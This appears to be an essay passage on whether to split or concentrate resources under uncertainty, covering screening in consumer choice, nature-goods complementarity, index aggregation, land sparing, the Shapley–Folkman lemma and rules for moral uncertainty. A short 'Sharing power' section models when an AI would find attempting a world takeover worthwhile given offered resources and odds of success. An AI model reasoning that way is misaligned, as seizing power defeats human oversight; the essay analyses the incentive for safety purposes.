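In a conjoint study, people choose repeatedly between products with different features, and researchers infer how much each feature matters. The usual analysis adds up the worth of the features, so a camera's low price can make up for its poor lens. Gilbride and Allenby (2004), in *A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules*, also allowed for screening, in which a shopper rejects every product that fails some requirement, then trades off the features of those that remain. They estimated that 92% of respondents in a camera study screened on at least one feature.

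When a preference is a strict requirement, a compromise can be worthless. Suppose someone is buying a camera for a friend who insists either on a powerful zoom or on a price below $200, and the buyer doesn't know which. A $250 camera with a modest zoom meets neither requirement, while a camera that meets one of them has some chance of pleasing the friend.

Wamhoff and Baumgartner (2021), in *A CBC-approach accounting to screening from both sides*, reanalysed the camera data, in which 302 people chose between six cameras or none in each of 14 rounds. Using a rule that rejects any camera below a minimum on some feature, they estimated that 72% of respondents screened. This is 20 points below the earlier estimate from the same answers, which suggests that the figure depends heavily on the estimation method. The same rule gave 82% for 148 students choosing smartphones and 68% for 121 students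 choosing printers.

Most of these shoppers had few requirements. In the reanalysis, 46% screened cameras on one feature, 21% on two and about 5% on three or more. A compromise is more likely to meet one or two requirements than five. The most common requirement was a maximum price, applied by 42% of respondents. A price limit may reflect what a shopper can afford more than what makes a camera good.

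It is also hard to distinguish a true threshold from a strong preference. Wamhoff and Baumgartner held out two choices per person and tested how well each model predicted them. The model without screening was right 44% of the time for cameras, 58% for smartphones and 56% for printers. Screening raised these figures to 46%, 62% and 59%. If most shoppers rejected products for missing a single feature, one might expect a larger improvement. However, conjoint studies are poorly suited to finding such cases because their designers usually choose features and prices that respondents will find acceptable, and so tend to leave out products that people would reject.

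Some thresholds may reflect a shopper's beliefs or a wish to save effort. When Wamhoff and Baumgartner let their model include maximum as well as minimum thresholds, they estimated that 67% of camera shoppers rejected cameras for being too cheap. They suggest that these shoppers took a low price as a sign of poor quality. If so, the shoppers might have been happy with a cheap camera they knew to be good. In *Estimating Heterogeneous EBA and Economic Screening Rule Choice Models*, Gilbride and Allenby developed a model that gives an economic reason for screening on some features but not others. If a shopper screens to avoid comparing dozens of products, a rejected product could still have been worth nearly as much to them as the one they bought.

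### Nature and manufactured goods

Environmental economists have tried to measure how easily manufactured goods can replace what nature provides. They often use a formula that covers the whole range from perfect substitutes to perfect complements. If C is the amount of manufactured goods, E is the amount of nature, and both matter equally, the score is

(½C^(1−η) + ½E^(1−η))^(1/(1−η)).

The number η is the elasticity of complementarity. When η is 0, the goods are perfect substitutes and the score is their average. The score approaches the geometric mean as η approaches 1, and the Leontief function as η grows without limit. Economists usually call the goods complements only if η is above 1, though any value above 0 makes them worth more together than apart.

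*Complementarity Preferences* (Drupp, Meya and colleagues, 2026) estimates η directly with an online experiment in Germany. Participants divided a budget 30 times between keeping money and planting trees in state forests, while the price of trees and the size of the budget varied. Someone who sees the two as near-perfect substitutes will put almost everything into whichever is cheaper, while someone who sees them as near-perfect complements will keep the amounts in a fixed ratio whatever the price.

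The researchers analysed 1,428 of the 2,181 participants, excluding those who rushed, answered inconsistently or ignored the prices. The median estimate of η was about 2.5, well inside the range for complements. It was similar whether the choices were real or hypothetical, and whether the money went to the participant or to the public. An earlier version, *Heterogeneous Substitutability Preferences* (2024), reports that people differed widely, with the middle half of the estimates running from about 1 to 12.

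About 20% of participants (286 people) had estimates above 20, which the researchers class as near-perfect complements. The exact size of these high estimates means little. When the researchers left out choices that looked like outliers, one participant's estimate jumped from 5 to 717, while the median for the whole sample rose only from 2.5 to 3.0. A participant who kept the two amounts equal as a rule of thumb would also count as having perfect complements, regardless of their views on forests.

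Indirect evidence points the other way. *Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay* (Drupp, Turk and colleagues, 2025) combined 735 estimates from 396 studies in which researchers asked people how much they would pay for environmental benefits. Under the formula above, η equals the percentage by which this amount rises when income rises by 1%. The reasoning is that if goods can't replace nature, people who have more goods will pay much more for the remaining nature.

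The central estimate was 0.59, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.72, which implies that nature and manufactured goods are mild substitutes. At 0.59, someone whose income doubles would pay about 50% more for the same environmental benefit. At the experiment's median of 2.5, they would pay almost six times as much as before.

The experiment measures the trade-off more directly, but only for trees in one country. The survey evidence covers 74 countries and many kinds of environmental benefit, but it compares different people answering different questions. One concern raised in the survey paper is that respondents anchor on suggested amounts, which would make richer and poorer people's answers too similar and bias η downwards. The paper also reports that η was 1.91 among the quarter of estimates from the richest samples and 0.67 among the quarter from the poorest. This narrows the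 gap with the German experiment but doesn't close it.

The table shows what the competing estimates imply, on a scale where having both goods in full scores 1.

| η | One good halved | One good missing | Both goods halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect substitutes) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.59 (surveys) | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 (experiment) | 0.65 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Unlimited (perfect complements) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

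The estimates differ most when one good is gone entirely. An agent that trades away all of nature for manufactured goods keeps none of the value by the experiment's estimate, but about a fifth of it by the surveys'. The estimates differ much less when an agent only halves one good.

The last column is the same in every row because halving everything halves the score whatever η is. We therefore can't use estimates of η to tell whether a half-sized package is worth half as much as a full one. Every function in this family is also concave, like the Leontief function. Strong complementarity therefore gives an agent a reason to keep nature and manufactured goods in balance, but doesn't by itself give it a reason to bet.

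### The Human Development Index

Designers of statistical indices face a similar question when they combine several measures into one score. The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index combines health, education and income, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Until 2010 it used the arithmetic mean, so a gain on one measure could fully offset an equal loss on another. The programme then switched to the geometric mean. *Improving the Measurement of Human Development*, a research paper for the programme by Herrero, Martínez and Villar (2010), had proposed this change. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, considers it arguably the most significant measurement innovation in that year's report.

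Suppose a country scores 0.90 for health, 0.90 for education and 0.30 for income, while its neighbour scores 0.66 for all three. The first country ranks higher by arithmetic mean (0.70 to 0.66) but lower by geometric mean (0.62 to 0.66). The geometric mean also rewards improvement in the lowest score most. Raising the first country's income score by 0.10 adds 0.063 to its geometric mean, while raising its health score by the same amount adds only 0.022. Under the arithmetic mean, either improvement adds 0.033.

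The HDI's switch to a geometric mean reflected its designers' judgement, not measurements of how people trade health against education. In NYU DRI's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, one of the designers explains that they wanted to introduce imperfect substitutability, so that a country gains more from whatever it has less of. Disque, Bos and Drupp (2025), in *Public Preferences for Index Aggregation Imply Lower Ocean Sustainability*, observe that where science doesn't settle how to combine such goals, the formula has so far reflected only the views of those who build the index.

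NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) agrees that perfect substitutability was dubious, but objects that the new formula sharply lowers the scores of many countries in sub-Saharan Africa. The formula's designer replied that people should judge a method by its principles, not by whether they like its conclusions. But the conclusions also matter when choosing between value hypotheses, because an implausible score for a country is some evidence that the formula misdescribes what is good.

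Disque and colleagues then surveyed the public about a different index, the Ocean Health Index, which is the arithmetic mean of scores for ten goals, such as biodiversity, clean water and tourism. Each of the 6,611 participants, from 12 coastal countries, saw three randomly chosen pairs of goals and made 20 choices per pair about how far to raise one goal's score at the expense of the other. A large majority treated the goals as complements. Drupp and colleagues report that recalculating the index with the median answers lowers the average country's score from 72 to 57. They attribute almost all of the fall to treating the goals as harder to replace, rather than to changing their weights.

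This is better evidence than a designer's judgement, but the question didn't separate participants' values from their beliefs about how the system works. Participants had to choose the scores that best represented a healthy system of people and ocean. Someone might prefer balanced scores because they value each goal for itself, or because they believe that fisheries and tourism will collapse if the water is dirty.

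### Sharing or sparing farmland

Farming can combine food production and wildlife conservation on the same land or separate them. Under land sharing, farmers leave room for wildlife in their fields and accept lower yields, so they need more land. Under land sparing, they farm a smaller area intensively and leave the rest as natural habitat. A fair way to compare the two is to hold food production constant and see which leaves more wildlife.

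For any one species, the answer depends on how its population density falls as yield rises, as Phalan, Green and Balmford (2010), in *Land use, food production, and the future of tropical forest species*, explain in connection with forest species in Ghana. Let y be yield as a fraction of the maximum, and let n(y) be the number of birds the whole region would hold if farmers worked all of it at that yield. If the region must produce a fraction P of its maximum output, sharing leaves n(P) birds. Sparing farms a fraction P of the land at full yield and leaves 1 − P wild, so the number of birds is

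(1 − P)n(0) + P·n(1).

This is the height at P of a straight line joining the two ends of the curve. Sparing leaves more birds if the curve is below the line at P, and sharing does if it is above. The comparison is the same as between splitting a budget and tossing a coin for it, except that sparing guarantees some land for both aims.

Suppose the region holds 100 birds when wild and none at full yield, and must produce half its maximum output.

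| How the population responds to yield | Sharing | Sparing |
|---|---|---|
| Falls fast at first: 100(1 − y)² | 25 | 50 |
| Falls steadily: 100(1 − y) | 50 | 50 |
| Falls slowly at first: 100(1 − y²) | 75 | 50 |
| Unaffected up to y = 0.3, then none survive | 0 | 50 |

In the last row, a third plan beats both. If farmers work 71% of the land at a yield of 0.3 and 29% at full yield, they produce the same amount of food, and 71 birds survive. No land stays wild or has the average yield that sharing would require. The best plan here is to farm as much land as possible at a yield just below the threshold.

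Ben Phalan and colleagues tested the idea in a 2011 study in *Science*, comparing crop yields with the densities of bird and tree species in south-western Ghana and northern India. Farming harmed more species than it benefited, and sparing was the more promising way to limit the damage for both birds and trees in both countries. For most of these species, even low-yield farming does much of the harm. According to Mongabay's *Controversial study finds intensive farming partnered with strict protected areas is best* (2011), the researchers accepted that their results don't prove sparing is best everywhere or for every group of species.

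Four years later, in *Land for Food & Land for Nature?*, Balmford, Green and Phalan (2015) reviewed the evidence and concluded that it largely supported sparing. All three had worked on the original research, so their review isn't independent. They left open how far the result extends to other species and to the benefits people get from ecosystems.

The strongest criticisms concern whether sparing would happen as planned. The ecologist William Laurance told Mongabay that he broadly agreed with the study, but he pointed out that many protected areas in the tropics suffer from encroachment. In the first row of the table, sparing loses its advantage if people clear more than half of the habitat that was meant to stay wild. Balmford and colleagues also ask whether there are fair and practical ways to tie higher yields to habitat protection. If farmers raise their yields and then farm the whole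 region anyway, no birds survive in any row.

Sparing also doesn't require any particular kind of farm. Rhys Green, who co-wrote the study, says in *Protecting wild species may require growing more* (2011) that the findings do not uncritically support large-scale agribusiness, and that high-yielding organic farming can be part of a sparing strategy. In *Would land sharing or land sparing allow more wild species to survive?* (2016), Green also lists ways to reduce how much food farms must produce, such as wasting less. If the region in the table had to produce only 30% of its maximum, the number of species in the first row would be 49 under sharing and 70 under sparing.

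### Large changes and unmeasured value

Most of this evidence comes from modest changes to familiar conditions, where a threshold can be almost impossible to detect. Drupp, Turk and colleagues used the smallest environmental improvement when a survey in their collection priced several sizes, because it was closest to what respondents knew. They assumed that preferences about small projects also hold for the whole world, although they acknowledge that goods might be substitutes locally and complements globally, or the reverse. They also cite Conte, Addicott and Millerhaller (2025), *Scarcity, willingness to pay for species, and imperfect substitutability with market goods*, as a reason to doubt that η stays the same as species become scarcer.

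Their paper includes a formula for what happens if people need some critical amount of nature, Ē. The value of nature relative to manufactured goods then grows each year by

η[g_C − g_E · E/(E − Ē)],

where g_C and g_E are the growth rates of manufactured goods and of nature. The researchers estimate these at 1.82% and −1.01% a year. With η at 0.59 and no critical amount, the relative value of nature grows by about 1.7% a year. If the world has twice the critical amount, the figure is 2.3%, which is not very different. If it has only 10% more than the critical amount, the figure is 7.6%. Someone who studied people's choices while nature was still plentiful could easily conclude that there was no threshold.

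As with the product and the geometric mean, choices between sure amounts also can't reveal attitudes to gambles. Participants in the German experiment would have made the same choices whether half of everything was worth half as much to them as the whole or only a quarter as much.

The farmland studies have the opposite gap, because they measure how many birds a landscape produces but not how people value trade-offs between species. Anyone who prefers more birds of a species to fewer will rank the plans for that species the same way. But sparing helps some species and harms others, so a government that knew every species' curve would still have to decide whether it is better to keep one species at its full population or two at half.

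## Does having enough resources, or separate places, make splitting safe?

Land sparing can protect more wildlife than land sharing because farms and wildlife each get land of their own. The same idea is the best reply to the worry about worthless compromises. An agent with enough resources can meet every hypothesis's threshold, and an agent that acts in many separate places can devote whole places to each hypothesis instead of dividing every place among them.

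### When the budget covers every threshold

Thresholds conflict only when the budget can't cover them all. In the earlier example, hypotheses A to D had thresholds of 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 2. With a budget of 1, the agent faced a knapsack problem and could satisfy at most two of them. A budget of 2 is enough to satisfy all four, so the agent no longer needs its credences to choose among them.

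A larger budget doesn't necessarily make splitting safe. If the agent divides a budget of 2 evenly, each hypothesis gets 0.5, which is too little for A, and the expected value is 0.60. If it divides the budget in proportion to its credences, C and D get less than their thresholds, and the expected value is 0.72. To meet all four thresholds, the proportional split needs a budget of 3 and the even split needs 3.2.

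The reply also depends on value levelling off at some point. If value grows with the square of resources without limit, doubling the budget quadruples every score, and betting beats splitting by the same ratio as before.

Some hypotheses take very few resources to satisfy. In *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a society in which most people would be content with a common-sense utopia, while a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible. The first group could turn the Milky Way into their utopia while the second settled all the other galaxies. The utilitarians would give up only about one part in 20 billion of what they could achieve, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted.

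MacAskill (2025) points out in *Better Futures*, the collected series of these essays, that how much an uncertain agent gains from such a bargain depends on normalisation. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.1 in the common-sense view and 0.9 in the utilitarian one. If each view scores 1 at its best, giving one galaxy, the Milky Way, to the common-sense utopia raises the expected value by almost 0.1. But if that utopia is worth only as much as one galaxy of the utilitarians' ideal, the agent gains a tenth of a galaxy's worth of value in expectation and loses nine-tenths, so it should give the Milky Way to the utilitarians as well.

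### Whole regions instead of shares

An agent that lacks the resources to meet every threshold may still be able to avoid a worthless compromise. Suppose it controls ten equal regions. Under each of two hypotheses, A and B, a region's score is the square of the share that hypothesis receives there, and the total score is the average over the ten regions. Splitting every region evenly scores 0.25 under both hypotheses, while giving each hypothesis five whole regions scores 0.50 under both. Tossing a coin to decide which hypothesis gets all ten regions also scores 0.50 on average, but it risks scoring zero under the true hypothesis.

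The same method works for the packages YYN, YNY and NYY. If only the full package counts, three towns that all adopt the majority choice, YYY, achieve nothing under any hypothesis. If each town instead adopts a different one of the three ideal packages, the result scores one-third under every hypothesis.

Dividing by region makes hedging safer, but not necessarily optimal. Value is now linear in the number of regions, so an agent with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B still maximises expected value by giving all ten regions to A. But an even hedge now loses only 0.10 in expected value, compared with 0.35 when the agent split every region. If value has diminishing returns in the number of regions, hedging becomes the best choice again. With square-root returns, for example, the agent should give seven regions to A and three to B.

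Splitting can score higher still if the most valuable places differ between the hypotheses. Forethought's essay suggests that some groups might want star systems with habitable planets while others want to preserve beautiful parts of the cosmos. Suppose five of the ten regions contain 90% of the possible value under A, and the other five contain 90% of it under B. Using the first five for A and the other five for B then scores 0.90 under both.

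An agent can divide time or decisions in the same way. Jane could give this year's donation to deworming and next year's to soup kitchens, provided each donation is large enough to achieve something by itself. But switching can be wasteful. Armstrong's robot, for example, lost a turn whenever it crossed the centre square.

### The Shapley–Folkman lemma

Suppose a zoo can afford either a lion or an eagle. Half of each would be useless, so a single zoo can't compromise, but a hundred zoos together can get very close to any compromise. If the target is 37.5% lions, 37 or 38 of them can buy a lion and the rest an eagle.

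The Shapley–Folkman lemma generalises this example. Each region has a list of the combinations of scores that the agent can achieve there under its hypotheses. Some compromises, like the half-lion and half-eagle, will be missing from the list. Suppose the agent could also achieve any average of the combinations on a region's list. According to the lemma, it could reach any total that these averages allow while using them in no more regions than it has hypotheses. In all the other regions, it would use combinations that it can actually achieve.

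With two hypotheses, the agent therefore needs imaginary averages in no more than two regions, however many it has. The economist Ross Starr first published the lemma in 1969, in a study of markets. As Starr (2010) summarises its significance, the sum of many non-convex sets is approximately convex. Here, the inward bends and gaps in the regions' Pareto boundaries almost disappear when the agent averages over many regions.

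Dey and Xu (2026), in *Asymptotically Strong Dual of Smooth Nonconvex Problems*, give a standard bound on the remaining error. With N hypotheses and k regions, real choices can achieve average scores within

√N · R/k

of any target that the imaginary averages allow. R is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the possible scores for a region. Suppose each region can score 1 under A and 0 under B, or the reverse, or 0 under both. Then R is about 0.71, and the bound is 1/k. The agent can get within 0.1 of its target with ten regions and within 0.01 with a hundred.

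The bound on the average shrinks because the error in the total stays roughly constant while the number of regions grows. Dey and Xu also prove that this total error shrinks to zero if enough regions have sets of possible scores that are smooth in a certain sense. Sharp thresholds don't meet this condition, so an agent that faces them can rely only on the standard bound.

*Bounding Duality Gap for Separable Problems with Linear Constraints* (Udell and Boyd, 2014) gives an example with thresholds. An agent has 9.5 units of funding for ten projects, each of which achieves nothing until it receives a full unit. An even split gives each project 0.95 units, and all ten fail. If the agent fully funds nine projects, it loses only one. By the bound given earlier for S-curves, thresholds never force the agent to lose more than one project's value, which is a tenth of the total with ten projects but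 only a thousandth with a thousand.

The agent still has to find the right plan. If it assumes that partial funding earns partial value, every way of spending the 9.5 units looks equally good, including the worthless even split. Udell and Boyd choose among the tied plans using a random linear function. With probability one, this selects a plan in which at most one project has partial funding.

The lemma is useful only if there are many more regions than hypotheses. Suppose an agent has a hundred regions and a thousand equally likely hypotheses, and that nothing of value is produced under a hypothesis unless a whole region is devoted to it. At least 900 hypotheses will have no region. Dividing the regions among a hundred hypotheses has the same expected value as devoting them all to one, but there is still a 90% chance that the true hypothesis has no region.

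### Linear hypotheses and hybrid goods

If three linear hypotheses each receive a third of the galaxies, the outcome achieves a third of the possible value according to each. That is too little for MacAskill and Moorhouse to call the future "mostly great", and they doubt that trade would produce a mostly great future if the correct view is linear. But hedging fails when a third of the resources produces much less than a third of the value, which doesn't happen here.

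A proportional share may still be small. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if one person in 1,000 is altruistic, altruists might make up about one in 100 people with roughly linear preferences. Even if all the altruists agreed on the correct view, they might hold only about 1% of the resources held by people with linear preferences.

Two hypotheses can both get more than a proportional share if the same resources serve both. Forethought's essay calls such views "resource-compatible". For example, one view might value only bliss and another mainly wisdom. A society of very blissful and very wise people would be a "hybrid good". If that society achieves 80% of the possible value under each view, it is much better than giving half the galaxies to blissful people and half to wise ones.

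Some pairs of views have no hybrid good. In the essay's example, Annie and Bob both value worship but disagree about which deity, and no activity counts as worshipping both. Either could probably gain more from a deal with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment, even though Annie and Bob seem to have more in common. Annie and Bob can still divide the temples, as in the linear case. But if each deity demanded that nobody worship the other, dividing the temples would fail under both views.

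MacAskill and Moorhouse think hybrids of linear views are unlikely to achieve much, because each view's best use of resources is probably very specific. The best single compromise may then be far worse than giving each view half the resources, as in the earlier example with fat-tailed scores.

Ord's *Moral Trade* describes how people with different moral views can make exchanges that both sides think improve the world. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can agree to recycle if Annie stops littering. A single agent that is unsure whether Annie or Bob is right doesn't need a trade, because it can recycle and not litter.

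Trade also gives people opportunities to threaten each other. For instance, someone could threaten to mistreat animals to extort resources from a person who cares about them. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out such threats, the future loses at most two percentage points of its value when goods and bads have equal weight. If bads weigh a hundred times as much as goods, the future becomes worse than extinction.

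Dividing resources into separate shares can also miss goods that several hypotheses value. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* discusses goods that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose three people have one unit of money each. A unit spent on a private good is worth 1 to its owner, while a unit spent on a shared good is worth 0.6 to each of the three. If they all buy private goods, each gets 1, but if they all fund the shared good, each gets 1.8. An agent that plans each hypothesis's region in isolation could likewise fail to fund goods that are worth more to every hypothesis.

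### Hypotheses about the whole

Dividing by region works if the value of each region doesn't depend on what happens in the others. Some hypotheses don't meet this condition. One might hold that the future is worthless if it contains any suffering, and another that people must leave everything beyond Earth untouched. Devoting 99% of the galaxies to either hypothesis achieves nothing by its standards if what happens in the remaining 1% violates them.

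Milder versions of the same ideas don't cause this problem. If each untouched galaxy is valuable in itself, leaving half of them untouched preserves half the value. If suffering is bad in proportion to its amount, preventing half of it prevents half the harm.

Even an absolute rule may require little sacrifice of other values. Suppose that A values thriving civilisations, B requires a future without suffering, and an agent can prevent all suffering by giving up 10% of A's value. It can then fill every galaxy with civilisations free of suffering and score 0.9 under A and 1 under B. The rule against touching the cosmos is much harder to combine with A, because settling any galaxy breaks it. An agent uncertain between those two hypotheses has to choose one to act on.

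### How one part in 10²² can cost half the value

A hypothesis can be almost as strict without having an absolute rule. MacAskill and Moorhouse show this for views that limit how much value humanity can add, with the limit so low that a utopia around one star would get at least halfway to it. Such a view must combine goods, such as flourishing lives, with bads, such as lives of suffering. It can subtract the bads from the goods and limit the result, or it can limit each separately before adding them together, which they consider more natural.

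Suppose a view sets separate limits on the value of goods and of bads, and treats the two symmetrically. Let g star systems of goods be worth 1 − 2^(−g), and g star systems of bads be worth minus that amount. One star system of goods is then worth 0.5, and two are worth 0.75. About 10²² stars are within reach, and filling nearly all of their systems with goods is worth almost exactly 1.

Now suppose that one of this civilisation's 10²² star systems goes to bads. The same proportion of the world's wealth today, about $400 trillion, is roughly four millionths of a cent. The bads are worth −0.5, so the whole future is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The remaining star systems can't make up for the loss, because the goods have already reached their limit.

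The table compares this view with two others. One subtracts bads from goods before applying the limit. The other puts no limit on bads, so every star system of bads subtracts another 0.5.

| Star systems of bads, out of 10²² | Bads subtracted first | Separate limits | No limit on bads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.001 | −4.00 |

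This sensitivity could undermine the bargain over the Milky Way. Suppose the people in the common-sense utopia hold the view with separate limits. They could have a perfect galaxy and still lose half the value if the utilitarians' 20 billion galaxies contained one star system's worth of suffering. The bargain would therefore need terms about what each side may do in its own galaxies.

A higher limit would make the view less sensitive to bads, but would also make it harder to get close to the maximum value. If the limits were a million times higher, one star system of bads would reduce value by only about 0.0000007 of the maximum, but a utopia around one star would also achieve only that fraction. Value would rise almost linearly until a civilisation had filled a very large number of star systems.

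Subtracting the bads first avoids the problem, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out a strange consequence. If vast quantities of goods and bads exactly cancel across millions of galaxies, adding one utopia around a single star can turn a future as good as extinction into a mostly great one. They also reject giving bads a much smaller limit than goods, because adding many bads and a few goods to an empty world would then make it worse at first, but adding more of the same mixture would eventually improve it.

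### Decisions that happen only once

Taking turns doesn't help with a decision that happens only once, such as whether to settle space. A lottery can give each hypothesis a fair chance beforehand, but the agent can still follow only one of them. It can make up for this under the other hypothesis only if its other decisions matter enough. Suppose an agent faces a hundred decisions, one of which determines 90% of the possible value under both A and B. If the agent follows A in that decision, the overall outcome can score at most 0.10 under B, even if the agent follows B in the other 99.

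An early decision can also remove the options favoured by a hypothesis whose turn comes later. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a majority could ban goods that it doesn't especially value but that a minority values highly.

### Sharing power

Splitting protects the true hypothesis only if that hypothesis receives a share. Carlsmith considers a future in which many powerful agents divide up the universe and optimise their own portions. If one makes paperclips, another staples and another thumbtacks, someone who values none of these is no better off than if paperclips filled the whole universe. He says people often expect a world with several powers to be less vulnerable to slight errors in values than a world with only one, but he hasn't found a strong argument for this when none of the powers has exactly the right values.

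Carlsmith is more hopeful about deliberate power-sharing and about "niceness", meaning giving some intrinsic weight to how things go according to another agent's values. Either could make conflict between people and AI systems less likely, because an AI has less reason to seize power if a future under human control already gives it much of what it values.

The strength of this incentive depends on how much the AI values additional resources. Suppose an AI scores 1 if it takes over the world and 0 if it tries and fails. If people offer it 1% of all resources and its values are linear in resources, it does better by attempting a takeover whenever its chance of success is above 1%. If that 1% instead gives it 99% of the value it could achieve, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 99%.

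Carlsmith notes that even a well-satisfied AI might seize power for the last 1% if it could do so very easily. Power-sharing also depends on credible commitments, since an AI that expects people to take back its share later has little reason to settle for it.

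## How do rules for acting under moral uncertainty handle these cases?

An agent that faces a single decision with a single budget can't give each hypothesis its own region or turn. Whether it makes a worthless compromise then depends on its decision rule. Philosophers have proposed several rules for people who are unsure which moral theory is true, and some of these rules lead to such a compromise.

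### Five rules and one budget

Hypotheses A and B again have credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the budget is 1, and each hypothesis's score is the square of the resources it receives. Maximising expected value puts the whole budget into A. Maximin picks the allocation whose lowest score is highest. Minimax regret picks the allocation that minimises the largest gap between a hypothesis's score and the best score it could have had. The Nash product rule picks the allocation with the largest product of scores. A weighted version first raises each score to the power of the hypothesis's credence.

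| Rule | Share to A | Score under A | Score under B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Maximin | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Minimax regret | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Nash product, unweighted | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Nash product, weighted | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Suppose instead that each hypothesis scores 1 if it gets at least 0.7 of the budget and 0 otherwise. Maximising expected value still funds A and yields 0.60. Under the other four rules, every non-random allocation ties, because at least one hypothesis always scores 0. The lowest score is therefore 0, the largest regret is 1 and both products are 0. An agent following any of these rules may split the budget evenly and score 0 under both hypotheses. It can avoid this by first rejecting any option that is worse than another under one hypothesis and no better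 under the other, but it will still be indifferent between funding A and funding B. A fair lottery for the whole budget would give each hypothesis an average score of 0.5 in both versions of the problem.

The weighted product does badly with squared value because its choice of split doesn't depend on whether returns increase or diminish. Maximising it is the same as maximising 0.6 log a + 0.4 log b, where a and b are the two scores. If value is resources to the power k, then log(xᵏ) is k log x, so k multiplies the whole expression, and among sure splits the rule picks 0.6 to 0.4 for every positive k. The expected value of that split is 0.72 for square roots, which is almost the best possible, but 0.28 for squares and 0.16 for cubes.

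Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, describe a family of rules that includes several of these rules. A parameter α sets how strongly a rule penalizes inequality between scores. The rule adds the scores when α is 0, multiplies them when α is 1, and approaches using only the lowest score as α grows without limit. If the credences serve as weights and value equals resources raised to the power k, the agent bets when k(1 − α) is at least 1 and hedges otherwise. When k is 2, for example, it hedges if α is above 0.5. When α is 1 or more, it hedges however large k is.

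### The case for maximising expected value

Philosophers usually call the first rule "maximise expected choiceworthiness", where an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of a person's reasons for it according to a theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues report that MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend the rule in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) by arguing that people should treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, for which maximising expected utility is the standard approach.

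A simpler rule, "my favourite theory", follows whichever theory has the highest credence. It also funds A here, but its choice depends on how the agent counts theories. If A comes in two nearly identical versions with a credence of 0.3 each, B becomes the favourite and the expected value falls to 0.40. Someone who maximises expected value adds the two versions' credences together and still funds A. The weighted Nash product is also unaffected by the split, but the unweighted one isn't, because counting A twice raises A's share from one-half to two-thirds.

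Critics object that expected choiceworthiness needs a common scale, and that a theory with enormous stakes can dominate every decision. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects can't suffer but devotes nearly all her time and money to helping them because there are about 10¹⁹ of them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt aren't certain that she is making a mistake.

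Kaczmarek and colleagues have a more basic objection, which is that they find it more attractive to look for the best compromise between moral theories than for the best gamble. But when returns are increasing, the best gamble is better on average than the compromise by each theory's standards.

### Bargaining between theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat moral theories as parties to a negotiation and use the weighted Nash product to find the deal they would reach. The product measures each theory's gain over a "disagreement point", the result if negotiations fail. Theories don't negotiate, so there is no fact about what that result would be. One candidate is the lowest score each theory could get, which is zero in the examples above.

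The bargaining rule avoids the bad split because it lets the agent use lotteries. When there are two options and the disagreement point is each theory's lowest score, the best deal is provably a lottery in proportion to the credences. With squared value, the agent gives everything to A with probability 0.6 and everything to B with probability 0.4. Both hypotheses then score higher on average than if the agent split the budget 60/40. The lottery does just as well with thresholds.

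One advantage of bargaining is that it doesn't require a common scale. Multiplying one theory's scores by ten multiplies every product by the same amount, so the choice stays the same. The rule also favours options that are good under every theory. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, two options each score 1 under one theory and 0 under the other, while a third scores 0.7 under both. Bargaining and maximising expected value select the third option over the same range of credences, between 0.3 and 0.7, so this example gives no reason to prefer either rule.

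Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider James, who is torn between charities for the poor and charities for animals and wants to give to both. If value is linear, the Nash product justifies splitting his money, but it ranks a weighted coin toss to decide which cause gets the whole sum equally high. They doubt that people who like to split would be just as happy with the coin toss. If value has increasing returns, the Nash product ranks the coin toss above the split, so bargaining theory doesn't support splitting in the case where it does the most harm.

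In 2019 they tentatively concluded that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. In the published 2024 version, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, they considered it neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

### A marketplace of theories

Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a different disagreement point. In their "moral marketplace", each theory has an imaginary representative who owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that theory. The representatives can spend their shares as they like or make deals with each other. If they make no deal, the agent splits its resources in proportion to its credences.

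The marketplace can avoid some worthless compromises, as the Mining Safari case illustrates. Giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and canaries in another. A rescuer gives equal credence to Peter Singer's view, on which a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's, on which it counts a quarter as much.

| Action | Score on Singer's view | Score on Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
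| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the bricks between the shafts kills every animal. Kaczmarek and colleagues call such literal proportionality absurd and treat the case as a choice between whole options. If the representatives make no deal, each has an even chance of deciding, which averages 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Both do better by agreeing to block neither shaft.

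With squared value, the representatives can't agree on a sure allocation to replace the proportional split. That split scores 0.36 under A and 0.16 under B, and any other makes one of them worse off. If they could pool the budget and draw lots for it, both would gain. Maximizing the Nash product would then give A a 60% chance of receiving everything, as in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version.

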